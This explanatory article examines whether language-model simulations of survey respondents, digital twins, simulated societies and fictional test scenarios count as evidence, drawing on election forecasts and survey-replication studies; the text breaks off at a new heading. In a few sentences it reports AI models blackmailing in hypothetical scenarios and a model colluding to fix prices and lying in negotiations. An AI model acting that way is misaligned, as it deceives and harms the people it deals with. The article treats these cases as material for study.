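# Can language-model simulations of people, societies and fictional scenarios count as evidence?

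## What is being simulated, and what is it meant to be evidence of?

Researchers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to simulate people and situations. A researcher may ask a model to answer an opinion poll as a retired nurse would, to supply the choices of a thousand shoppers, to run a small town of invented residents, or to act as a company's AI agent in a made-up crisis. The researcher then draws a conclusion from the model's text, sometimes about nurses or shoppers and sometimes about the model itself. Much of the appeal is cost. According to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a simulated interview takes a few seconds and costs pennies. Researchers can also simulate situations that nobody could stage with real people. Whether their conclusions hold depends on how the text was produced and what they want to learn from it.

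### How a language model produces a character

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a token given the ones before it is written $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a higher probability than "bananas" after "Can you come", but a lower one after "Can you eat". To produce an answer, software picks one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the pick is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

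Language models learn to simulate characters from their training text. In the first phase, pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum posts well. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about people, so to predict it well the model needs some representation of who is speaking and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a purely pre-trained model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has long wanted it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to track separately what Linda and David each know.

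In the second phase, post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that this refines one of the many characters the model can already produce. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tells users that they are talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

A persona prompt asks for a different character. Here is an invented one, with a survey question at the end:

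> You are a 58-year-old woman in a small town in Ohio. You left school at 18, drive a school bus, go to church most weeks and usually vote Republican. Answer as this person would. How often do you trust the federal government to do what is right: always, most of the time, some of the time, or never?

A model might return "Some of the time." Each detail in the profile shifts the probabilities of the four answers, much as "eat" shifted the probability of "bananas". Argyle and colleagues wrote their profiles in the first person, using details from real survey participants. One profile described a young, white, upper-class man who was conservative and a strong Republican, and ended with a request for four words that typically describe supporters of the Democratic Party. The model returned "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

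A language model's internal activity changes when it switches character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) prompted three openly available models to play 275 roles, recorded their internal activity as they replied, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts were at one end of that direction, and consultants and reviewers were at the other, near the default Assistant. When the researchers artificially pushed the activity away from the Assistant's end, the models took on other roles more fully. Without that push, they often switched only partly. A model told to be a lawyer, for example, would typically give legal advice while still describing itself as a language model. A model answering a survey as a bus driver may also switch only partly, in which case some of its answer would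 come from the Assistant.

Thousands of real women fit the bus driver's description and disagree about the federal government, so it is unclear which of them the answer represents. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to them. They compared the simulated answers with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile and with the actual person's answers. The correlation with the average was 0.59 for one model and 0.55 for the other, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the actual person (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). So a persona prompt produces something close to a guess at the typical answer for a profile, and reflects the individual's own views much less.

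The model also doesn't settle on a complete person before it answers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one at the start. Similarly, it is undecided whether the bus driver has children until some piece of text settles it.

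### The forms that simulations take

The simplest form is the *silicon sample*, Argyle and colleagues' term for a set of survey answers that a model produces from many persona prompts. A *digital twin* simulates one real individual. Researchers put that person's interview, survey answers or records into the prompt, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would.

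A *generative agent* is a language model with a persona, a memory and the ability to act in a simulated environment over time, like the residents of the small virtual town in *Generative Agents* (2023). In a *simulated society*, many such agents interact, and researchers study group-level outcomes, such as whether a rumour spreads or opinion splits into camps. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) limits its critique to simulations of this kind. A *fictional test scenario* puts an AI system into an invented situation to see how it behaves. Anthropic, for instance, mentions models that engage in blackmail in hypothetical scenarios.

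### Stand-in use and subject use

All these forms produce text from a model, which researchers use for two purposes. In *stand-in use*, the model represents something outside itself, usually people, and researchers draw conclusions about what it represents. In *subject use*, they draw conclusions about the model's own behaviour.

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to play the manager of a struggling parts supplier and negotiate a price. The model writes an email claiming that a rival buyer has offered more, which is false in the story. Marks and colleagues describe a similar simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise a business's profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied during negotiations.

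The email is very weak evidence about managers. No manager took part, and the false claim reflects the model's estimate of what such a text would contain. That estimate draws on novels, news reports and films as well as real correspondence, and is also shaped by post-training. Lying businessmen are common in fiction, so the model could have written the same email even if real managers hardly ever lied. The email does show directly that the model writes lies under this prompt, whether or not the model resembles a manager.

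Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*. They hold that a claim about people requires experiments showing that simulated and human behaviour correspond, while for a claim about AI, both matches with human findings and departures from them are informative. The same study format can serve either kind of claim. A researcher can give a model a standard economic game about sharing money to predict how people would share, or to find out how generous the model is, and the transcripts could be identical. The two uses also depend on each other. A central argument of *AI Behavioral Science* is that tests of a model's own behaviour help establish when researchers can rely on it as a research instrument.

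Subject use has limits too, because the email is a single draw from a distribution of possible outputs. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore asks researchers to report at least the number of draws and the spread of answers, and to repeat the test with different wordings. It also warns that a provider can change a model between tests, and that different contexts can bring out different behavioural profiles in the same model. The email is more worrying if the prompt merely set a profit target than if it ordered the manager to lie, since in that case the email shows only that the model follows such orders.

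Researchers also disagree about whose behaviour this is. Shanahan and colleagues, writing mainly about models before post-training, argue that there is only role-play "all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. On their view, a lying character shows that the model can produce liars, not that it has a hidden agenda. They concede that the distinction starts to look moot once role-play has real effects, for example through email. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant character explains a great deal of what chatbots do, but they leave open whether some goal-directed behaviour comes from outside any character. The dispute matters for predicting what the model will do under untried prompts, but not for the narrow claim that this model writes lies under this prompt.

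### How much a result should change one's mind

"Worth very little" can have a number. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is the probability of that result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* sets out the law of likelihood, under which a result supports one hypothesis over a rival exactly when the result is more probable under the first. The strength of the support is the result's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. A ratio below 1 favors the rival, and a ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way.

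Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its customers prefer a new package design. It runs a silicon sample, and the simulated customers prefer the new design. From earlier projects, in which it later asked real customers, the firm knows that its simulations favour the new design in 80% of the cases where customers prefer it and in 20% of the cases where they don't. In 100 projects like this one, customers would prefer the new design in 20, and the simulation would favour it in 16 of those. The simulation would also favour it in 16 of the 80 projects where customers didn't prefer it. A favourable simulation would therefore be right in 16 of 32 cases, so the firm should raise its estimate from 20% to 50%. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1.

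Suppose instead that the model is biased towards novelty, so the simulation favours the new design 80% of the time whatever customers think. The ratio is now 1. The simulation is favourable for 16 of the 20 good projects and 64 of the 80 bad ones. Good projects therefore make up 16 of the 80 favourable results, or 20%, the same share as before the simulation. Simulating ten thousand customers instead of one thousand would not help, because they would all have the same bias.

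The email containing the lie has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the hypothesis that managers commonly lie in negotiations, and a very high ratio for the hypothesis that this model writes lies under that prompt. The denominator, the probability of seeing the result if the hypothesis is false, is harder to estimate than the numerator. Reproducing several well-known human findings in a simulation gives some information about the numerator. Estimating the denominator requires testing how often the simulation produces false findings, using cases where the true answer is "no effect" or "no preference".

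### Two yardsticks for comparing simulations with people

People do not always give the same answer when a researcher asks them the same question again later. How often they do is called *test-retest agreement*, and it is the usual benchmark for predictions of individual answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues asked 1,052 American adults the same questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of answers agreed 79.5% of the time, while simulations from demographic profiles matched people's first answers 60.4% of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 people, also repeated part of its study in a fourth round to obtain such a benchmark.

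Some studies divide a simulation's accuracy by people's test-retest agreement and report the result as normalised accuracy. A score of 1.0 means that the simulation matches people's answers as often as they match their own two weeks later. The demographic simulations of Park and colleagues score 60.4/79.5, or 0.76. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everybody requires no knowledge of individuals, yet it was right 59.3% of the time, which normalises to 0.75. Scores can also exceed 1.0. Someone who picks one answer 80% of the time and another 20% will agree with themselves on only 68% of occasions, while a simulation that always gives their favourite answer will be right on 80%.

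The other yardstick, used for experiments, is the *treatment effect*, the difference in outcome that an experimental condition causes. Suppose people are randomly assigned to read a charity letter with or without a photograph. If 46% donate after reading the letter with the photograph and 40% donate after reading the one without it, the treatment effect of the photograph is 6 percentage points. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write the hypothesis that one version of a text produces a higher average response than another as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s_1] > \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s_2]$, where $Y$ is the response and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two versions. In a simulated experiment, the researcher gives the model persona prompts with one version or the other and compares the average answers.

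A simulation can be accurate about the effect of a change but wrong about how people answer, or the reverse. If 40% of people actually donate after a plain letter and 46% after one with a photograph, a simulation that returns 70% and 76% greatly overestimates how many people donate but correctly estimates that the photograph adds six percentage points. One that returns 40% and 60% is right about the plain letter but makes the photograph's effect look more than three times as large as it is.

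## How can the output of any simulation be evidence about the world?

Both yardsticks need real people's answers for comparison. Researchers often turn to a simulation because they have no such answers, for instance when they want to know how a rumour would spread under rules that no social network has yet adopted. Without those answers, it is unclear why a program's output should be evidence about people at all. Philosophers and social scientists argued about this long before chatbots existed, and the programs they discussed were simple enough that we can see where the evidence comes from.

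### Growing a pattern from simple agents

An agent-based model is a program in which many simulated individuals interact, each following rules that a programmer wrote. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, argued that such models give social science its own kind of explanation. To explain a large-scale pattern, such as a norm or a market price, a researcher has to show how individuals with limited information, dealing mostly with their neighbours, could have produced it. Epstein's motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", or in logical notation:

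$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \supset \neg Ex)$$

For any pattern $x$, if nobody has grown it ($\neg Gx$), nobody has explained how it emerged ($\neg Ex$). Under this formula, growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it but may not be enough.

One of Epstein's examples is a model of the Anasazi, who vanished from Long House Valley in Arizona around 1300. Archaeologists wanted to know whether a worsening environment alone could explain their disappearance. The modellers reconstructed drought, water and potential maize yields for each hectare and year from 800 onwards. They placed simulated households where the real ones had stood and gave them rules for choosing homes and plots. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and crashed around 1300, but it was generally too large and never disappeared. On one interpretation, Epstein wrote, the valley could still have supported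 people, so institutions or culture probably played a part in their leaving. This conclusion about real people is only as reliable as the climate data and household rules behind it, and it would fail if real families needed much more maize than the simulated ones.

Epstein also saw that different rules can grow the same pattern. Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure, draws a convincing spleenwort by starting with the tip, then adding a few outer branches, then a chunk of root, but no plant grows in that order. Rules that reproduce a pattern are therefore only a "candidate explanation". When several candidates fit equally well, Epstein wanted researchers to choose between them using evidence about individuals, perhaps from a psychology laboratory. His later essay *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) proposes using evolutionary algorithms to search for many sets of rules that grow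 the same pattern, so researchers know which candidates they have to tell apart.

### Inference or experiment?

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, distinguish two ways of learning about the world. In discovery, a researcher interacts with the thing being studied, as Robert Millikan did when he suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to measure the charge of an electron. In inference, a researcher works out what follows from things already known. Beisbart and Norton classify all simulation as inference. A program that simulates a pendulum starts from an equation for its acceleration and applies it over thousands of tiny time steps, each of which a person could check by hand. Its results about real pendulums therefore depend on the equation and other inputs it was given.

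Random numbers don't add facts about the world to a simulation. Beisbart and Norton used them to estimate π/4, which is about 0.7854. In one series, 100 random numbers gave 0.8163 and 10,000 gave 0.7851. The extra numbers only made the calculation more precise.

A simulation's results can surprise the person who wrote it, even if they follow entirely from its assumptions. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) explains this by comparing simulations to thought experiments whose consequences follow from the premises, but not obviously. How far to trust those consequences depends on the theory behind the premises. In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock contrasts a program that works out whether a rug fits a room with one that works out whether it suits the room. The geometry is so well settled that the first program seems merely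 to calculate the answer, but there is no agreed theory of taste to build into the second. Bullock also discusses a proposal to replay a Super Bowl many times in a video game to find out whether the result was a fluke. The outcomes of the replays would depend on what the game's designers had assumed about the two teams.

*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disputes the view that simulations are arguments. It grants that simulations respect the logic of arguments but denies that people learn from them as they do from arguments. It calls them "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of thing. Researchers still have to show that this thing is similar enough to what they want to learn about.

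Morgan (2005) argues in *Experiments versus models* that experiments support stronger inferences about the world than models do, and are better at isolating new phenomena. An economics experiment captures a piece of the real world in an artificial setting, while a model is an artificial world built to represent the real one. Participants in an experiment bring traits that the researcher never thought to include. But a system made of the same material as its target isn't always the better guide to it. A laboratory tank of air and water is made of the same material as the weather, yet a computer model containing neither is far better at forecasting tomorrow's rain. The two systems need to behave alike in the respects that matter to the question. Sharing a material is one reason to expect that they will, and researchers who use a simulation need a different reason.

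### What changes with a language model

The Anasazi modellers wrote down their rules, so a critic could read them and object. In a language-model simulation, no one writes a rule for how a simulated voter will react to a rumour. The reaction depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, mostly to fit human text. Beisbart and Norton's point still applies, because whatever the output contains about people came from the training or the prompt. But the training text contains far more about people than any programmer could put into rules. The simulation is also opaque in a further way, because its premises are as hard to see as their consequences.

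The output therefore resembles a compressed and altered record of what people have written. The model retains patterns from that writing but loses most individual passages, and post-training and the prompt then change its output. Such a record can be informative. If many people have described how bus drivers talk about the federal government, a simulated bus driver may reflect those descriptions, so a researcher has some reason to take the answer seriously as a hypothesis.

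More runs add nothing to the record, just as more random numbers added no facts to the estimates of π/4. The record itself is uneven, because some people write little and people lie more about some subjects than others. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, point out that treating a persona as a stand-in assumes that the training data captures the relevant distribution of human behaviour. They add that researchers must establish empirically whether it does, separately for each domain.

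In subject use, by contrast, the researcher is studying the language model itself. Changing a prompt and observing the reply is then an experiment in Beisbart and Norton's sense, because the researcher is manipulating the system under study.

### Three ways to get a human-like result

Suppose a hundred simulated users post on a simulated social network and split into two hostile camps, much as real users do. The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) lists three processes that could produce this result. The model may have reproduced a pattern from the many accounts of online polarisation in its training text. It may have followed its assigned roles, writing what committed partisans would post because the prompts described such people. Or the agents may have started out moderate and moved apart in response to one another's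 posts.

The argument then takes three steps. Different mixtures of recall, role compliance and interaction can generate the same distribution of outcomes. A close match to human data therefore cannot reveal which mixture was at work. So a researcher who wants to use the simulation in place of human evidence needs an identification strategy, meaning explicit and testable assumptions that rule out the other explanations. In terms of the likelihood ratio:

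$$\frac{P(\text{split} \mid \text{interaction})}{P(\text{split} \mid \text{recall or role compliance})} \approx 1$$

Language-model agents make Epstein's problem of rival rules harder. The Anasazi modellers knew which rules had produced their simulated crash and were unsure only whether real households had followed them. Researchers who use language-model agents also don't know what process produced the simulated result.

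There is evidence that recall or role compliance could explain a simulation's output. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that two models correctly inferred the underlying social experiment in 53.1% of cases when given the instructions from earlier simulation studies. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) warns that researchers can inadvertently tune prompts and settings until they guarantee the outcome they want.

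A dispute over one experiment shows how far researchers can separate these processes. In the naming game, a program repeatedly pairs up agents from a population, and each picks a word or letter. Both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. Populations of language-model agents came to share a single choice without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models could be repeating what the research literature says about such games. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and correctly gave repeating the choice as the best move after a match, though fewer could predict how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also noted that after a match, agents discarded all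 words except the matching one, which made further matches more likely.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, gives the experimenters' answer. Each model played as if it faced a single opponent, and if every agent had stuck to the first word that worked, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would have stayed divided. Recall also fails to explain why small groups of agents committed to another word could overturn an established convention, since a model repeating the game's known outcome would have kept the established word. Some populations of one Llama model abandoned their convention without any committed agents.

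These results are hard to explain as recall of the ending, and they show that the history of interaction mattered. They are much weaker evidence that human conventions form in the same way. Populations of individually unbiased agents still favoured particular words, and the strength and direction of this bias differed between models, as one would expect if it were a property of the models. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with no correct word to remember, partly to avoid leakage. They suspect that leakage would be more likely in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, because in informal tests most models gave existing literature as the basis for their choices.

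Researchers can separate these processes by changing something that affects them differently. If agents who cannot read one another's posts still split into camps, interaction was not the cause. If the split vanishes once the prompts stop mentioning partisanship, role compliance becomes the more likely explanation. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes this approach by measuring the effect of an intervention that corresponds to the proposed rule and checking whether the effect persists across models and wordings. Recall is the hardest process to rule out, because a model may recognise the structure of a famous experiment even under new labels. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, or looking inside the model with sparse autoencoders, which separate its internal activity into interpretable features. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for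 Social Simulations* (2026) uses such tools to adjust traits like the desire for risk directly instead of through a persona prompt.

### Why prediction can survive the argument

A barometer predicts storms without causing them, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Similarly, if reactions to charity letters follow regularities that people have written about, a model that merely recalls those regularities may forecast the response to a new letter. The position paper accepts that simulations with OpenAI's GPT-4 correlate strongly with the measured effects of hundreds of experimental comparisons, some of which are later than the model's training data. According to the paper, this is compatible with simulated respondents failing other tests, such as stability over time, because predicting an outcome does not require reproducing the process behind it.

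The paper's title goes too far, however. The packaging firm could learn from its simulated customers without knowing how they reached their preferences, because it knew how often earlier simulations had been right. A forecast with a known error rate is evidence about the outcome. The argument does rule out treating an accurate forecast as evidence about the process that produces that outcome in people. The paper itself allows simulations to supply forecasts and hypotheses.

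The argument also allows for predicting the effects of interventions. Sending a charity letter is an intervention, and a model that has predicted the effects of such letters well can help predict the effect of another, even if nobody knows the mechanism. Its record is much less help with something unlike the tested cases, such as abolishing tax relief on donations. To rely on the model in such a case, researchers need some reason to think that the process that made the earlier forecasts accurate still operates.

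### A ladder of claims

The amount of checking a simulation needs depends on the claim it is used to support. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) recommends stronger tests as claims move from exploration to mechanisms to policy. Zhao and colleagues grade simulations on a similar scale, from a sandbox with no stated target to a model with evidence for its proposed mechanism. They illustrate the scale with an invented simulation of polarisation on a social network, showing what four increasingly ambitious claims would require.

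The most modest claim is that something is possible, such as that agents on this network can split into hostile camps. To support it, researchers have to define a split in advance, find one, and check that it doesn't depend on one model or on one prompt wording that all but demands it. Stronger claims need more than convincing transcripts, yet in a review that Zhao and colleagues cite, 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on how believable the simulation seemed. Even a robust split shows only what language-model agents can do. To conclude that people could split for the same reason, researchers need evidence that the agents' behaviour is plausible for people.

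To claim that a simulation *predicts an outcome*, for example that a real platform with similar features will polarise, researchers need a record of its forecasts for comparable platforms whose outcomes could not have been in the model's training data. The record must include platforms that did not polarise, because otherwise a simulation that always produces hostile camps would appear perfectly accurate.

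Researchers who claim that *a mechanism is supported* have to say what the cause is. In the invented example, they propose that the feed drives people apart by promoting posts that attract a lot of engagement. They then have to state which part of the simulation represents which part of the real platform, make the simulated feed promote those posts less, and see whether polarisation falls. They also have to test rival explanations and compare the effect with findings on real users. Showing that each agent remembers facts and stays in character doesn't help much, because it explains little about why a whole network polarises.

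The strongest claim is that *an intervention is justified*, for example that the platform should change its feed. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) warns that simulated experiments tend to recover effects for the population that the model generates. These effects carry over to people only under demanding conditions. The simulation must also include the mechanism through which the change would work. If it has no ranked feed, researchers can represent a new ranking only as an instruction in the prompt, and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that this can both hide real effects and create false ones. A good record of predicting the effects of very similar changes can make up for not knowing the mechanism, but a new kind of change needs evidence that the mechanism operates in people. Since the platform must also weigh the size of the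 benefit against possible harms, the most direct check is to try the new feed on a small, randomly chosen group of real users first.

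## How closely do simulated respondents match real surveys?

Opinion surveys are the easiest way to build a record of how accurate simulations are, because real answers to thousands of questions already exist. On familiar political questions, the average simulated answer is often within a few points of the real one. Simulations are much less reliable for particular groups, newer topics and how answers relate to one another, and sometimes an ordinary poll or a simple statistical rule does better.

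### The first comparisons

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, on thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. They turned each participant's answers into a short backstory and had GPT-3 predict how that person had voted. The predictions matched the real votes about 90% of the time.

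That figure is high partly because the backstories included party and ideology, and most people who call themselves strong Republicans vote for the Republican. A rule that assigns every partisan to their own party's candidate would also be right most of the time, so GPT-3's contribution is how much more accurate it was than that rule.

Argyle and colleagues wanted to test more than votes. They were interested in what they called *algorithmic fidelity*, or how well the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those within particular groups of people. If churchgoing goes with conservatism in one group but not in another, a faithful model should reproduce both patterns. Their third experiment tested this with eleven items from the 2016 survey, including age, church attendance, interest in politics and vote. For each participant, they hid one answer,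 gave GPT-3 the others in the form of an interview, and had it supply the missing one. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated using Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated answers and 1 for answers that determine each other. Cummins (2025) recomputed the result in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* and found that the associations in the GPT-3 data correlated at 0.72 with those in the human data and differed from them by 0.05 on average.

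In every pair, though, one of the two answers came from the real participant, so the experiment showed that GPT-3 could supply a missing answer in a real person's record, which is easier than producing the whole record.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, gave ChatGPT personas based on real ANES participants from 2016 and 2020. Each persona rated 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The overall averages looked much like the human ones, but the ratings varied far less. If half of a population rates a party at 20 and the other half at 80, a simulation in which everyone answers 50 gets the average right but misses the division. Low variation also makes the results look more precise than they are, because statisticians calculate a survey's margin of error from the spread of its answers.

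Researchers use such surveys to explain attitudes as well as measure them. They often run a regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same. Bisbee and colleagues ran regressions on both sets of ratings and found that the simulated ones would often have led a researcher to different conclusions. The same prompt also gave different answers over three months, so a second team could repeat the study exactly and fail to reproduce its results.

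### Polls and elections in 2026

The models in those studies are now several generations old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. There was some reason for optimism, because the interview-based twins of Park and colleagues had matched people's General Social Survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers when retested. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calls that figure encouraging but hard to evaluate without the underlying data. Pew's twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds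 that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that simulated respondents are substantially less accurate for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This undercuts one of the main hopes for simulated respondents, that they could represent people whom pollsters struggle to reach.

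Most comparisons of this kind use polls whose results may already have been in the model's training data, for example through newspaper reports. Verasight, a survey company, avoided this problem in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) by forecasting 14 US Senate races before anyone had voted. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed statistical description of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then gave the probabilities of each persona's vote. The company froze these forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

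Its measure of error was the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. With $\hat m_i$ as the forecast margin between the two parties in race $i$ and $m_i$ as the actual margin,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{14}\sum_{i=1}^{14}(\hat m_i - m_i)^2}$$

The error in the margin was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 points for the polling averages. An 8.3-point error corresponds to about four points in each candidate's share. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls predicted 10.

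Both methods overestimated the Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. The squared RMSE is the square of this average lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so removing the lean leaves typical errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Roughly half of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. The remaining gap is based on only 14 races from one election, so it could easily change in the next. The simulation was clearly no improvement on freely available polls, but a forecast with an 8-point error might still help in a race that nobody has polled.

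Elections also suit the method unusually well, because party identification predicts much of the vote. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight reports on a system called THESEUS that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating. Its errors were far larger on recent or little-discussed topics, where the worst miss was 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help either.

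THESEUS was also much less accurate about groups than about the population. Its average error was 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model pulled every group towards an even split. Suppose half a population are Democrats, 5% of whom approve of the president, and half are Republicans, 85% of whom approve, so overall approval is 45%. A simulation that returns 18% for Democrats and 72% for Republicans is 13 points wrong about both, but its overall figure is right. An accurate overall figure is therefore weak evidence that the group figures are accurate. In Verasight's first test, which used a 2025 survey of 1,500 adults, the error on frequently asked political questions was within four points overall, but *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* puts it at ten points on average for subgroups and up to 30 for the smallest ones.

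Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while Verasight's simulations understated them. In the Senate test, the simulated gaps were mostly in the right direction but too small, with a correlation of 0.79 against group estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. Both findings may be right. If 60% of a group favours a policy and researchers always take the most likely answer for each persona, the whole group may appear to favour it. If they instead average the probabilities, as Verasight did with votes, and the model's probabilities are too close to 50%, the same group may come out at 54%. The questions and profiles also differed. Whatever the reason, researchers cannot correct simulated group differences by shrinking or stretching them all by a standard amount.

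Neither Verasight nor Pew is neutral. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Pew relies on such surveys too. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) states that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to model public opinion. A company that sells simulated respondents might have worked harder to make them accurate. But Verasight couldn't influence the election returns, and its forecasts were fixed before the returns existed.

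### Against simpler predictions

A researcher may be able to match a five-point error without any language model. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) compares results with and without one for groups within European countries, such as women over 65 or people with a degree. Imam founded the company that sells the simulation, so his incentive is the opposite of Verasight's.

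He fine-tuned an openly available language model, meaning that he trained it further for this task, on more than 12 million published results for population groups in about 40 countries. For each new question the model received the national result and predicted how far a given group would depart from it. The error measure was the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(p,\hat p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|p_k-\hat p_k|$$

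Here $p_k$ is the share of the group that chose answer $k$ and $\hat p_k$ is the predicted share. If a group split 50%, 30% and 20% across three answers and the prediction was 45%, 35% and 20%, the distance is 0.05, so 5% of the answers would have to change for the two to match.

Imam compared the simulations with three simple methods. The first gives every group the national figure. The second, carry-forward, adds the most recently published gap between the group and the country to the national figure. The third, a demographic statistical model, instead adds the group's typical difference on earlier questions with the same answer format. If pensioners in a country usually choose "strongly agree" four percentage points more often than everybody else, the model adds four points.

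| Method | Error on 278 held-out questions | Error on later survey releases, mostly repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| National figure | 5.56% | 5.06% |
| Carry-forward | 5.54% | 4.05% |
| Demographic statistical model | 5.09% | 4.96% |
| Imam's language model | 4.49% | 4.58% |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | – | 3.72–3.88% |

On the 278 held-out questions, the language model's error was 12% lower than the statistical model's, and it was more accurate on 168 of them. An earlier version, trained on less data, did not beat the statistical model. On the later releases, Imam's model was less accurate than carry-forward, a method that needs only the previous survey and some subtraction. Two general-purpose models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, did best there. They were also clearly better than Imam's model on questions whose wording was not in its training data, with errors of 3.7% and 3.3%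 against 4.7%. Leakage could explain part of Claude's advantage. People answered the later surveys after the release of the model that Imam fine-tuned, but Claude's training data could still include some of the results.

The language model had a clearer advantage in predicting which way groups differ. Among 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, it got the direction right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model. So these simulations contain information that simple demographic averages lack. The gain is modest in absolute terms, as going from the national figure to Imam's model moved about one answer in a hundred to the right place.

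All of these methods also started from the real national result, so they relied on a survey that had already been run. One of Imam's examples, a simulation of a planned metro closure, suggests how much this starting point matters. A conventional formula predicted that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behaviour. The language model predicted 11.8% when it started from this estimate and 45% when it did not. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows the true figure, but the 45% is hard to believe because, without the estimate, the model's answers barely depended on how long the delay was.

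### Answers about buying

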